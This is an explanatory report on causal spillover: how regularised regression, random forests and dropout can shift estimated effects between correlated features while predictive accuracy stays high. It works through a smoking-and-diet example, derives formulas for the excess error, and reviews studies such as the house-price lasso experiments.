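# Causal spillover: why accurate predictive models can give biased effects for correlated features

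## Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

Causal spillover is an error in which a predictive model's weight for one input includes part of the effect of another, correlated input. The model can still predict well. Suppose a researcher uses smoking and diet to predict lung cancer, and heavy smokers also tend to eat badly. In thousands of patient records, the researcher will find that both habits are associated with the disease and that rather few people have one habit without the other.

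A clinic and a health ministry might both want a model of these records. The clinic wants to predict who will fall ill so that it can decide whom to screen. It hardly cares whether the model attributes the risk to smoking or to diet, since most of its high-risk patients both smoke and eat poorly. The ministry has money for only one campaign and wants to know what would change if people smoked less or ate better, so it needs a model that separates the effect of smoking from the effect of diet.

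A model can predict an outcome accurately and still give the wrong effect. In a made-up example, smoking and poor diet are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the outcome is a risk score. One extra standard deviation of smoking raises the score by 1, and diet has no effect, but the fitted model has slopes of 0.8 for smoking and 0.2 for diet. For somebody one standard deviation above average on both, the true expected score is 1, and the model correctly predicts 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If the ministry improves everyone's diet by one standard deviation while smoking stays the same, the model implies that the score will fall by 0.2, even though it wouldn't change.

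In machine learning, the inputs are called *features*, such as smoking and diet. The *effect* of a feature is how much the outcome would change if that feature changed and the other features in question stayed the same. Smoking's effect is 1 here, and the model's estimate of it is 0.8. *Collinearity* is strong correlation between features, such as height and leg length, and ρ is the correlation between two features. *Bias* is the average estimate over repeated samples minus the true value, so the error in a single estimate is not itself bias. If a thousand research teams each drew a fresh sample and their estimates of smoking's effect averaged 0.8, the bias would be −0.2.

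A neural network has no single slope for each feature, so Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, calculate the slope of the prediction with respect to one feature at every data point and average the slopes. They call the result the average conditional effect (ACE), which equals the ordinary coefficient in a linear model.

People can easily mistake an answer to the clinic's question for an answer to the ministry's, especially when software ranks a model's features by importance. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, warn against assuming that a feature is worth manipulating because it is informative about the outcome. Allison (2014), in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis*, distinguishes prediction from causation by the user's goal. A user who wants the best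 guess about an individual from whatever information is available is predicting. The question becomes causal when the user asks what would happen if one of that individual's characteristics changed, and missing variables then matter in a way they don't for prediction.

### Which variables to hold fixed

A *confounder* is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Suppose, unlike in the numbers above, that bad food does raise the risk of cancer, and that lack of money makes people more likely to smoke and to eat bad food. Lack of money then confounds the effect of smoking, because some of the extra cancer among smokers comes from their food. A *mediator* is a step on the causal path from the feature to the outcome, such as the genetic damage in lung cells through which smoking causes tumours. If we compare only people with equal damage, most of smoking's effect disappears from the comparison,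 because smoking causes cancer through that damage.

A *collider* is a variable caused by both the feature and the outcome, or by causes of each. For example, lung volume is a collider if smoking and tumours both reduce it. Among people with the same low lung volume, those who smoke little must have lost it for some other reason, possibly a tumour. Comparing people with equal lung volume therefore makes smoking look less dangerous than it is. Adding a collider such as lung volume can still improve a model's predictions, because it carries information about who is ill.

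*Backdoor adjustment*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. The analyst draws the assumed causal links as arrows and finds every path between feature and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. The analyst then holds fixed a set of variables that blocks all of those paths and includes nothing the feature affects. In the example, the path runs from smoking back to lack of money, then to diet, then to cancer. Holding diet fixed blocks it, even if nobody has recorded income. Pichler and Hartig use nearly this structure in a simulated lung-cancer study.

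Following the rule means including diet in the model alongside smoking, with which it is correlated. The adjustment then works only as well as the training method can separate the effects of the two. Pichler and Hartig point out that linear regression can separate them, and they set out to learn whether other methods can too.

### Collinearity alone brings noise, not bias

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between observed and predicted outcomes. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same.

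If the model is correct, these coefficients are unbiased at any correlation short of a perfect one. "Correct" here means that the outcome really is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and that the noise averages zero whatever values the features take. Nothing in that condition mentions ρ. (At ρ = 1 the two features are the same variable on different scales, and infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit equally well.)

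What collinearity does is make the coefficients noisy. Least squares estimates smoking's coefficient from the part of smoking that diet does not predict, because only there does one vary without the other. For features with variance 1, that leftover part has variance 1 − ρ². With *n* people and noise of variance σ², the variance of the estimated coefficient is roughly

Var(β̂₁) = σ² / (n · (1 − ρ²)).

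Correlation therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, about 2 at ρ = 0.7, 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. With 400 people and σ = 1, the standard error (the estimate's typical error) is 0.05 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.115 if ρ = 0.9. Reducing it to 0.05 at ρ = 0.9 would require about 2,100 people.

The errors also tend to have opposite signs, so when smoking's coefficient is too low, diet's is usually too high. A single regression on 400 people could therefore give 0.8 and 0.2 by chance, since an error of 0.2 is less than two standard errors. The next sample might give 1.15 and −0.15. Averaged over many samples, the estimates return to 1 and 0. Spillover bias is the error that remains after this averaging, and we can't tell from one fitted model whether its error is due to bias or chance.

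This noise is a problem for anyone estimating effects. Dormann and colleagues (2013) note in *Collinearity*, a review for ecologists, that the inflated variance can lead researchers to identify the wrong features as relevant. Allison would tolerate much more collinearity in predictive work, and would keep both of two highly correlated features if each adds predictive power.

Bias needs a further cause, which may lie in the training method or the data. In training, the cause may be *regularisation*, which is anything that holds a model back from fitting the data fully, such as a penalty on large coefficients. Regularisation can penalise one large coefficient more than two moderate ones on correlated features. In the data, the cause may be an unmeasured confounder, a collider among the features, or a feature measured with error. When either kind of cause is present, the correlations help determine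 which features the displaced effect is assigned to.

People accept the first kind of bias on purpose. Under standard assumptions about the noise, no unbiased estimator that is linear in the outcomes has lower variance than least squares, so a linear method with steadier coefficients has to pay for them in bias. Hoerl and Kennard said as much in 1970 in the title of their paper on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients: *Biased Estimation for Nonorthogonal Problems*. ("Nonorthogonal" features are, in effect, correlated ones.)

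### What an unbiased prediction is

Pichler and Hartig write that a predictor can be unbiased even if its estimated effects are biased, as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data. Whether this is true depends on which of three meanings "unbiased" has. The earlier estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 can illustrate this, now treated as averages over repeated samples so that their errors are bias and not chance.

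The weakest meaning is that predictions are right on average over the population, with overshoots and undershoots cancelling. The example model meets this standard because its error for any one person is 0.2 × (diet − smoking), and both features average zero. The standard is low, since a model that ignored smoking and diet and gave everyone the average risk would also meet it.

A much stricter meaning is that predictions are right on average at every input value: for people with a given level of smoking and a given diet, the prediction, averaged over training samples, equals their mean outcome. Bias has this meaning in the standard breakdown of prediction error that Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out:

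expected squared error = variance of the noise + bias² + variance of the estimate.

For a person one standard deviation above average in smoking, with an average diet, the example model predicts 0.8, but the true value is 1. A slope is the difference between predictions at neighbouring inputs, so a model that predicts correctly for every combination of smoking and diet also has the right slopes. If regularisation biases the effects, it must therefore also bias the predictions for some combinations.

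However, if a confounder is missing from the features, the slopes of the mean outcome are not the causal effects. Such a model could then get both the mean outcome and its slopes right at every input value and still mislead the ministry about the effects.

Most practitioners check the last meaning, that the error on new cases is close to the best attainable. They usually measure it with an *in-distribution test*, which uses cases from the same population as the training data, with the same correlations among features. (In an *out-of-distribution test*, the correlations or other properties differ.) The example model does very well on an in-distribution test. Its predictions are noticeably off only for people whose smoking and diet are at least one standard deviation apart, which is about one person in forty if ρ = 0.9 and both features follow a normal distribution. Over the whole population,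 the expected squared error rises by 0.008, from 1 to 1.008 if the noise has variance 1.

Spillover usually leaves the population average and the test error nearly unchanged, so Pichler and Hartig's statement holds for both, but under regularisation it does not hold for predictions at individual input values.

### Where the term comes from

This concern predates the term "causal spillover". Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a model of how nature had produced the data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions from them. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted. Breiman sided with the 2%. He held that predictive accuracy was the obvious measure of how well a model reproduces nature, and advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand the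 reasons for it.

The same paper contains good evidence against relying on accuracy alone. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression. Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations generally come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables they make look important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He suggested averaging over many competing models, which makes predictions more stable but does not establish which variables actually matter.

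Shmueli turned the distinction into practical advice for every stage of an analysis. She argued that researchers who want to explain try to keep bias low, whereas those who want to predict minimise bias and variance together, and will sometimes choose a "wrong" model because it predicts better than the correct one. She mainly criticised the opposite of the ministry's mistake, because researchers in economics, psychology and other fields often assumed that a model that explains well must also predict well. She reported that of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, 52 made predictive claims, and only seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing.

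In ecology, Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences* that the field's popular criteria for choosing between models favor those that reproduce outcomes well, which does not guarantee accurate causal effects. Arif and MacNeil (2022) gave the same warning in the title of their paper, *Predictive models aren't for causal inference*. Pichler and Hartig (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review for ecologists, also described the use of these methods for causal inference as disputed.

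The term "causal spillover" comes from Pichler and Hartig's 2023 preprint. They used it for cases where a causal effect shifts onto a collinear feature that has none; this report also uses it when that feature has a weaker effect. They coined "causal greediness" for the reverse case, in which a strong feature absorbs the effect of a weaker correlated one. They were fairly optimistic about the problem, arguing that some algorithms, especially neural networks, can produce nearly unbiased effect estimates if researchers choose features by backdoor adjustment, and that prediction and explanation conflict less than people assume. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Inductive bias in Machine Learning Models*, they called the concerns valid but said that choosing the right method can mitigate them.

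Not every ecologist accepted the warnings of 2022. In *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, Nichols and Cooch (2025) defend predictive models that researchers set up to test specific causal hypotheses. But they agree that relating one outcome to a long list of variables without a causal hypothesis yields ideas to test and no useful conclusions about causes.

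## Why test error says little about how an effect is divided

When a model assigns part of smoking's effect to diet, its predictions are wrong only for people whose smoking and diet do not match. The increase in its test error therefore depends on how many such people are in the test data. For a linear model, a short formula gives the exact increase.

### The excess error of a linear model

Suppose a person's outcome is y = x'β + e. Here x is the list of that person's feature values, β is the list of true effects, and x'β is the sum of each value times its effect. The noise e averages zero whatever the features are. A fitted model has coefficients β̂ in place of β, and δ = β̂ − β is the list of its errors. On a new case the model misses by

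y − x'β̂ = e − x'δ.

Squaring the right-hand side gives e², (x'δ)² and a cross term, −2e(x'δ). The cross term averages zero because the noise is unrelated to the features. The e² term averages σ², the noise variance, which no model can avoid. The rest is the *excess error*, the expected squared prediction error beyond that of the best possible predictor:

excess error = average of (x'δ)² = δ'Σδ.

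Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, a table of their variances and covariances (with every feature measured from its average). Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, state the same formula and interpret it as the squared error in the coefficients, weighted by Σ. The weighted and unweighted errors are equal when the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Otherwise, one can be small while the other is large.

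With two standardised features (average 0, variance 1), the formula becomes

δ'Σδ = δ₁² + δ₂² + 2ρδ₁δ₂.

If the features are positively correlated and the two errors have opposite signs, the last term is negative and cancels much of the first two. Moving an amount d of effect from the first feature to the second makes the errors −d and +d, so

excess error = 2(1 − ρ)d².

If both coefficients were too high by d, the excess would be 2(1 + ρ)d². At ρ = 0.9, that is 19 times the excess when one is too high by d and the other too low by d. A good test score is therefore strong evidence about the sum of the two coefficients but weak evidence about how the model divides that sum. Research on *benign overfitting*, in which models fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, relies on the same property. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) describes how the covariance weights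 coefficient errors differently depending on their direction.

### A transfer of 0.3

In the smoking and diet example, the true effects are 1 and 0, the correlation is 0.9 and the noise variance is 0.09. Pichler and Hartig used these values in one of their simulations, which also included three other features. Suppose the fitted model has coefficients of 0.7 for smoking and 0.3 for poor diet.

The variance of the outcome is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to that variance, so a perfect model would have an R² of 1 − 0.09/1.09 = 0.917. The fitted model has an excess error of 2 × 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.018, which raises its mean squared error to 0.108 and lowers its R² to 0.901. Misplacing 30% of smoking's effect therefore reduces R² by less than two percentage points.

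An analyst also wouldn't know that anything was missing. The squared test error is 0.108, but the analyst doesn't know the noise variance, and a perfect model of a slightly noisier disease would have the same error.

We can apply the same fitted model, without retraining, to populations where the correlation between smoking and diet is stronger or weaker. The true effects and the noise stay the same, so a perfect model would get 0.917 in every row.

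| Correlation in the test population | Excess error | R² of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.916 |
| 0.9 (as in training) | 0.018 | 0.901 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
| −0.9 | 0.342 | 0.60 |

The coefficients are equally wrong in every row. An analyst who randomly splits one dataset into training and test cases sees only the result in the second row. If the features were even more correlated in the test population than in the training data, the model would appear even more accurate.

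A health programme can break the correlation in the same way. If it reduces smoking and improves diet by one standard deviation each, the model correctly predicts a fall of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If it improves diet alone, the model predicts a fall of 0.3, but the true fall is zero. If it reduces smoking alone, the model predicts a fall of 0.7, but the true fall is 1. The ministry would still choose the right campaign, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. But if the model transferred just over 0.5 of the effect from smoking to diet, it would rank the diet campaign first, and R² would still be about 0.87.

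Even a model that leaves out smoking would predict fairly well. If nobody had recorded smoking and the analyst predicted the outcome from diet alone, the best coefficient for diet would be 0.9 and R² would be 0.74, although diet has no effect on the outcome.

### How much effect can move unnoticed

Turning the formula round gives the largest transfer compatible with a given excess error:

d = √(excess error / (2(1 − ρ))).

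Suppose an analyst accepts an excess error of 0.01, which in the example is less than one percentage point of R². This allows a transfer of 0.07 when the features are uncorrelated, 0.22 at ρ = 0.9, and 0.71 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, the model could therefore attribute most of smoking's effect to diet with an excess error of only 0.01.

These figures assume that one coefficient loses exactly what the other gains. If the second coefficient instead takes the value that minimizes test error given the first, the first can be off by slightly more, up to √(excess error / (1 − ρ²)), or 0.23 at ρ = 0.9. Collinearity inflates the variance of a least-squares estimate by the same factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), because people whose smoking and diet differ are as scarce in the training data as in the test data.

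With more than two features, the share of one feature's variance that all the others together can predict replaces ρ². That share can be high even if no pair of features is strongly correlated, so a table of pairwise correlations can miss the problem. For example, a feature that is almost the sum of nine unrelated features has a correlation of only about 0.33 with each of them, yet the nine together predict it almost perfectly.

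Researchers call the set of all models whose error is below a chosen limit the *Rashomon set*, after Breiman's Rashomon effect. For linear models with two features, this set is an ellipse in the plane of possible coefficients. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows two such ellipses with the extreme values of one coefficient marked. As the correlation rises, the ellipse becomes longer and thinner. Its long axis runs in the direction that transfers effect from one feature to the other.

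At ρ = 1 the ellipse never closes. The cost of a transfer, 2(1 − ρ)d², is then zero for any d, so coefficients of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and even (−4, 5) give identical predictions for everybody. With more features the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) notes that its volume goes to infinity when features are linearly dependent. (A ridge penalty would make the volume finite again, but the penalty would then be choosing the split, since the data cannot.)

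Flexible models have the same freedom, though no comparably simple formula describes it. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 cases with four features. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.75 and identical, curved effects on the outcome. The third had a weaker effect, and the fourth had none. They then independently trained five neural networks of the same design, and all five accounted for more than 98% of the variance in test data.

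The researchers then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, to compare the networks on a case in which all four features had the same value. By symmetry, the two correlated features should have received equal shares. SHAP ranked the second feature above the first in four of the five networks and below it in the other, which had the second-lowest test error.

Breiman had proposed averaging many good models to settle such disagreements. When Laberge and colleagues did so, the averaged model predicted better than any of the five, but it still gave the second feature 4.65 and the first only 3.90. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) had already noted that many different averaged models may fit well, so averaging can just replace a choice among models with a choice among averages.

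Laberge and colleagues prefer to report only what every good model agrees on. In their example, they would report that both correlated features matter more than the other two, without ranking the correlated pair. This sensible rule would have stopped the ministry from reading too much into 0.7 and 0.3. But the analyst has to consider the whole set of good models, since five networks trained in the same way could agree because they share a bias.

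### What test error can settle

Predictive accuracy still contains some information about effects. If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, δ'Σδ is zero only when every coefficient error is zero. So if the outcome is linear in the features, the model with the lowest possible expected error has the right coefficients, even at ρ = 0.99.

Telling two specific models apart does not always take much data. If the correct model and the (0.7, 0.3) model were scored on the same people, the noise would largely cancel in the comparison. With normally distributed features and noise, about 90 test cases would put the expected difference in error at two standard errors. At ρ = 0.99, this would take about 800 cases. But an analyst never has a candidate model already known to be correct. Many models have nearly the same error, and any of them may score lowest in one test sample.

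Test error also doesn't show which coefficient is wrong. In the example, coefficients of (0.7, 0.3) give an excess error of 0.018, but so do (1.3, −0.3), (0.87, 0) and (1, 0.13). The first pair understates smoking's effect, the second overstates it, the third is wrong only about smoking, and the fourth is wrong only about diet. A ministry that knew the excess error precisely would still not know whether to trust the model about smoking, diet or neither.

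The argument that minimizing error determines the coefficients also assumes that the model class is correct. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) studies image models, where this assumption cannot be relied on and models with indistinguishable accuracy can use different features. Even the correct coefficients are causal effects only if the features satisfy the backdoor criterion, and the features that predict best often do not.

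*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest set of features that makes all others redundant for prediction. This set consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct consequences and the other direct causes of those consequences. In the lung-cancer example, it would include lung volume, which is a collider, so the best predictor would give a misleading effect for smoking even with unlimited data.

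### When the more biased model wins

Test error counts variance as well as bias, so choosing the model with the best score can mean choosing more bias. For least squares with normally distributed features and a correct linear model, Wan and colleagues give the expected excess error as

σ²p / (n − p − 1),

where p is the number of features and n the number of training cases. All of this is variance, because the estimates are unbiased. With smoking and diet alone and 100 training cases, it comes to 0.002. A method that always returned (0.7, 0.3) would have an excess of 0.018 and lose badly.

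With many features, a method that divides an effect wrongly can compete more closely with least squares on test error. For 100 features and 600 training cases, again with noise variance 0.09, least squares has an expected excess error of 9/499, which is also about 0.018. A hypothetical method that always moves 0.2 of smoking's effect to diet but gets the other 98 coefficients exactly right has an excess error of 0.008, less than half as much. No real method would get the other 98 exactly right, but the comparison shows how a method can predict better than least squares despite a sizeable, repeatable error in one effect, if it reduces the noise in the rest.

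Even with two features, leaving out one that has a real effect can lower expected test error while biasing the other's coefficient. Suppose diet does have a small effect of 0.05, smoking's effect is still 1, and there are 100 training cases. Least squares on both features has an expected excess error of about 0.0019. If the analyst leaves diet out, the error falls to about 0.0014, because smoking stands in for most of what diet contributed and there is one fewer coefficient to estimate. But the smoking coefficient now averages 1.045 because it has absorbed most of diet's effect, which is a small case of causal greediness.

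Wan and colleagues note that a model that lacks relevant features can still predict better than the full model, because leaving out each feature reduces variance. This reduction shrinks as the sample grows, but the error from omitting a relevant feature does not. With enough data, the smaller model would therefore predict worse.

### House prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) showed this in real data in *Machine Learning*, published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. They predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 variables in the 2011 American Housing Survey, using 51,808 owner-occupied homes. One of their methods was the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

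They first compared methods by training on 10,000 homes and testing on the other 41,808. The lasso predicted slightly better than ordinary least squares, with an R² of 43.3% on the test homes against 41.7%, even though its penalty biases the coefficients. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in each score. The 95% interval for the lasso ran from 41.5% to 45.2%.

In the earlier example, an excess error of 0.018 was enough to hide the transfer of 0.3. The variance of log house values was about 1.16, close to the 1.09 used in that example, so the errors are on a similar scale. The lasso's mean squared error on more than 40,000 homes was 0.656, with a standard error of 0.025, so an excess of 0.018 would be smaller than one standard error. A single score could not reveal such an excess, although comparing two models on the same homes would be more precise.

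The lasso had not used the number of dining rooms, which might suggest that dining rooms are unimportant to the price of a house, given everything else. To test how far such a reading can be trusted, Mullainathan and Spiess divided all the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each. They chose the strength of the penalty once, on a random tenth of the data, and used it in all ten fits so that any differences between them could come only from the samples.

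Each of the ten lassos left out more than half the variables, but a variable in the model for one group was often missing from the model for another. Mullainathan and Spiess found few stable patterns, although R² stayed roughly constant. They explain that correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, are substitutes for prediction, so which one the lasso uses can depend on chance differences between samples. In an ordinary regression, the same ambiguity would have appeared as large standard errors, but the lasso's output is only a list of variables and their coefficients, with no such warning.

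The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can stay stable while the fitted model changes. It is weaker evidence about the size of the errors in the estimated effects, because nobody knows the true effects of these variables on house prices. The chart of the ten fits also shows only whether each coefficient was zero. A move from 0.001 to zero counts as a change even though it hardly alters the model, so some of the apparent disagreement may be trivial. Each group contained different homes, so the result shows variation between samples, which is not in itself bias.

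Mullainathan and Spiess also argue that bias is present. When the penalty removes a variable, the correlated variables that remain can take over part of its effect, as they would if nobody had measured it. They relate this to omitted-variable bias, except that here the omitted variable is in the dataset. Theory rules out the problem only under strong conditions. They cite a 2006 result by Zhao and Yu that, as the sample grows, the lasso will select the right variables if only a few matter and none of the irrelevant ones is even moderately related to the relevant ones as a group. They take the ten house-price fits as a sign that housing data do not meet those conditions.

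Common practice in prediction can make this problem worse. Mullainathan and Spiess typically add redundant variables on purpose, such as an indicator for the census region when the data already identify the state, because a penalised model can then represent a regional pattern with one coefficient instead of several. The extra indicator would create the exact collinearity of the ρ = 1 case in an ordinary regression. It can improve the predictions of a penalised regression, where the penalty determines how the effect is divided between state and region.

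## How training methods shift effects between correlated features

If test error barely depends on how a model divides an effect between correlated features, the division must depend on something else in training. For linear models, we can work out exactly what each method does. Suppose again that smoking has an effect of 1 and poor diet has none, and that both features are standardised with a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data, least squares returns coefficients of 1 for smoking and 0 for diet, written (1, 0), and any other result is due to bias from the training method, not chance.

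### Ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b₁ (smoking) and b₂ (diet) that minimise

mean squared error + λ(b₁² + b₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coefficients of (1, 0) incur a penalty of λ, but (0.5, 0.5) incurs only half as much. Both pairs predict almost equally well, so a weak penalty is enough to move the estimates a long way.

How far the two coefficients move is easier to see from their sum and difference. The covariance matrix Σ has two *eigenvectors*, directions in which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, and each has an *eigenvalue*, the factor by which it does so. Moving along the first eigenvector, (1, 1), raises both coefficients together, and its eigenvalue is 1 + ρ = 1.9. Moving along the second, (1, −1), raises one coefficient and lowers the other, and its eigenvalue is 1 − ρ = 0.1. The eigenvalues also measure how much people vary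 in each direction.

The ridge solution is b = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ, where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, this multiplies the true value by s/(s + λ). As *Double Descent* (2024) points out, the factor is close to one when s is large and close to zero when s is small. The true sum and the true difference are both 1, so a penalty of 0.1 gives

sum = 1.9 / (1.9 + 0.1) = 0.95

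difference = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50.

Smoking's coefficient is half the sum plus half the difference, or 0.725, and diet's is half the sum minus half the difference, or 0.225. If the features were independent, both eigenvalues would be 1 and the same penalty would give coefficients of 0.91 and 0. Correlation therefore triples the loss to smoking's coefficient, from 0.09 to 0.275. Diet's coefficient gains most of that loss, while the excess error is only 0.015.

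*Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains that, with any number of features, ridge shrinks the true coefficients more along directions in which the training data vary less. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) plots ridge coefficients against the penalty and notes that they change most for the features most correlated with others, such as a pair with a correlation of 0.90. In the smoking example, spillover raises diet's coefficient to at most 0.31, when λ is about 0.44, and heavier penalties shrink both coefficients towards zero.

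People use ridge for the same shrinkage that causes the bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that when features are highly correlated, least squares must invert a nearly singular matrix, and that ridge fixes this by adding λ to every eigenvalue. Here, adding 0.1 doubles the smaller eigenvalue, which makes the estimated difference more stable but also halves it.

The same textbook warns that ridge results depend on the units of the features, which is why analysts usually standardise first. Suppose an analyst instead recorded diet on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The same diet effect would then need a coefficient only a tenth as large, with a hundredth of the squared penalty, so ridge would shift weight from smoking to diet. The change of units alone would move the standardised estimates for smoking and diet from (0.725, 0.225) to (0.66, 0.31).

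A penalty of 0.1 on the average error is heavy, equal to a penalty of 100 on the total error for 1,000 people. Cross-validation is a standard way to choose λ (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). It tests each candidate penalty on held-out parts of the data. With unlimited data and only these two features, it would choose a penalty of zero and the bias would disappear. Holding the penalty fixed shows what ridge does when limited data or many features make some penalty worthwhile.

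### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso penalises absolute values. It minimises

½ × mean squared error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|).

(The ½ only keeps the formulas short.) Coefficients of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) now incur the same penalty, so the lasso penalty doesn't favour evening them out. Pichler and Hartig give the same explanation of spillover for the lasso, ridge and elastic net, which is that these methods push a strong effect towards collinear features where the loss from shrinkage is smaller. This fits ridge well, but not the lasso with two features.

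The lasso raises a feature's coefficient only while the feature's covariance with the remaining error exceeds the penalty λ. Smoking's coefficient therefore stops at 1 − λ, which is 0.9 when λ = 0.1. Diet's covariance with the remaining error is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, just below λ, so diet's coefficient stays at exactly zero. The lasso shrinks smoking's effect but moves none of it to diet, so the coefficients are (0.9, 0), the same as for independent features.

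Now suppose diet has a small real effect, so that the true effects are 1 for smoking and 0.1 for diet, and the penalty is 0.2. The covariance between smoking and the outcome is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, so smoking's coefficient stops at 0.89. Diet's remaining covariance with the outcome is 1 − 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.199, which is just below the penalty, so the lasso drops diet. Many analysts then refit the surviving features by least squares to undo the shrinkage. The refit gives smoking a coefficient of 1.09, which includes nine tenths of diet's effect.

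This is causal greediness. It adds only 0.0019 to the prediction error, so the refitted model looks excellent. The same penalty would remove an effect of 0.1 even if the features were independent, so correlation isn't why the lasso drops diet. But with independent features, the refit would give smoking a coefficient of exactly 1, and the model would just lack diet's effect. When the features are correlated, the missing effect shows up in smoking's coefficient.

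The lasso can also produce spillover when there are more than two features. Suppose smoking and diet are uncorrelated and each has an effect of 1, while coffee drinking has no effect but has a correlation of 0.6 with both. A coefficient of 1 on coffee can stand in for coefficients of 0.6 on smoking and 0.6 on diet. The lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so it penalizes the single coefficient of 1 less than the two that add up to 1.2. With a penalty of 0.2, the lasso gives smoking and diet coefficients of 0.71 each and coffee 0.14. Without coffee in the model, smoking and diet would get 0.8 each.

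The *elastic net*, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, combines the ridge and lasso penalties. *Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2018) gives two reasons for combining them: ridge leaves many small coefficients that are hard to interpret, and the lasso cannot select more features than there are observations. In the smoking example, an elastic net that splits a penalty of 0.1 equally between the two gives (0.79, 0.13), which is between ridge's (0.725, 0.225) and the lasso's (0.9, 0).

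While both features are in the model, the absolute part of the penalty subtracts the same amount from each coefficient, so their difference doesn't change. The squared part shrinks the difference, which causes the spillover. The absolute part can cancel the spillover only if it is much larger than the squared part. With a squared penalty of 0.05, the absolute penalty would have to reach 0.3 before diet's coefficient fell to zero, and by then smoking's would have fallen to 0.67.

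### Hiding features: random forests and dropout

Some methods cause spillover without penalizing coefficients, because they hide features during training. A decision tree predicts by splitting people into smaller and smaller groups, such as heavy and light smokers. A *random forest* averages many such trees and lets each split use only a random subset of the features. This makes the trees less alike, which can reduce the error of their average. But if smoking is missing from the subset, the tree will split on diet instead, because people who eat badly get more cancer.

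In a linear version of the problem, an analyst fits one regression on smoking alone and another on diet alone. The first gives smoking a coefficient of 1, and the second gives diet the same 0.9 as before. Averaging the two models gives (0.5, 0.45), which makes the two habits look almost equally harmful. The excess error is 0.048, so R² is still 0.87. If the features were independent, the average would be (0.5, 0), which would halve smoking's estimated effect but assign none to diet.

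LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, averaged many unpenalised regressions, each fitted to a random subset of people and features. In the limit of many people and features, the average with the best subset size predicted exactly as well as the best ridge regression. For a large ensemble, hiding features mattered but sampling people made no difference, as long as each regression had more people than features.

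The proof supports the idea that hiding features acts like a penalty, but it assumes the features are independent, so it can't show how correlated features share an effect. It is also about prediction error, not coefficients.

Real forests should do somewhat better than the average of two regressions. Each of LeJeune and colleagues' models is fitted to a fixed subset of the features, whereas a forest draws a new subset at each split. After a tree splits on diet, smoking may be available at the next split, and it still predicts cancer among people with similar diets. Deep trees can therefore recover part of smoking's effect that an early split attributed to diet. How much they recover has to be measured by simulation, and Pichler and Hartig still found strong spillover in forests.

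*Dropout* hides inputs or internal units of a neural network at random during training. For the inputs of a linear model, we can calculate its effect exactly. At each training step, the method sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p, so that the average prediction stays the same. The random hiding makes the prediction vary around that average, and this variation adds to the squared error. For standardised features, the expected error becomes

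mean squared error + (p / (1 − p)) × (b₁² + b₂²).

This is ridge regression with λ = p/(1 − p). A dropout rate of 0.3 gives λ = 0.43 and estimates of (0.50, 0.31). This λ happens to be almost exactly the penalty at which diet's coefficient peaks. More data do not weaken the penalty, because the method hides inputs at the same rate regardless of sample size.

Engineers often apply dropout to a network's hidden units, which combine the inputs, and the equivalence can fail in that case. In a linear network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit can compute the same weighted sum of smoking and diet. Hiding one unit then removes a share of the whole prediction rather than one particular feature. This penalizes large predictions, which shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion and transfers no effect between them. Pichler and Hartig, whose networks showed spillover at a dropout rate of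 0.3, suggest that dropout hides effects in the same way as a forest does. The algebra supports this explanation for dropout on inputs, but for dropout on hidden units, the cause would have to be something the linear model leaves out.

### Stopping early

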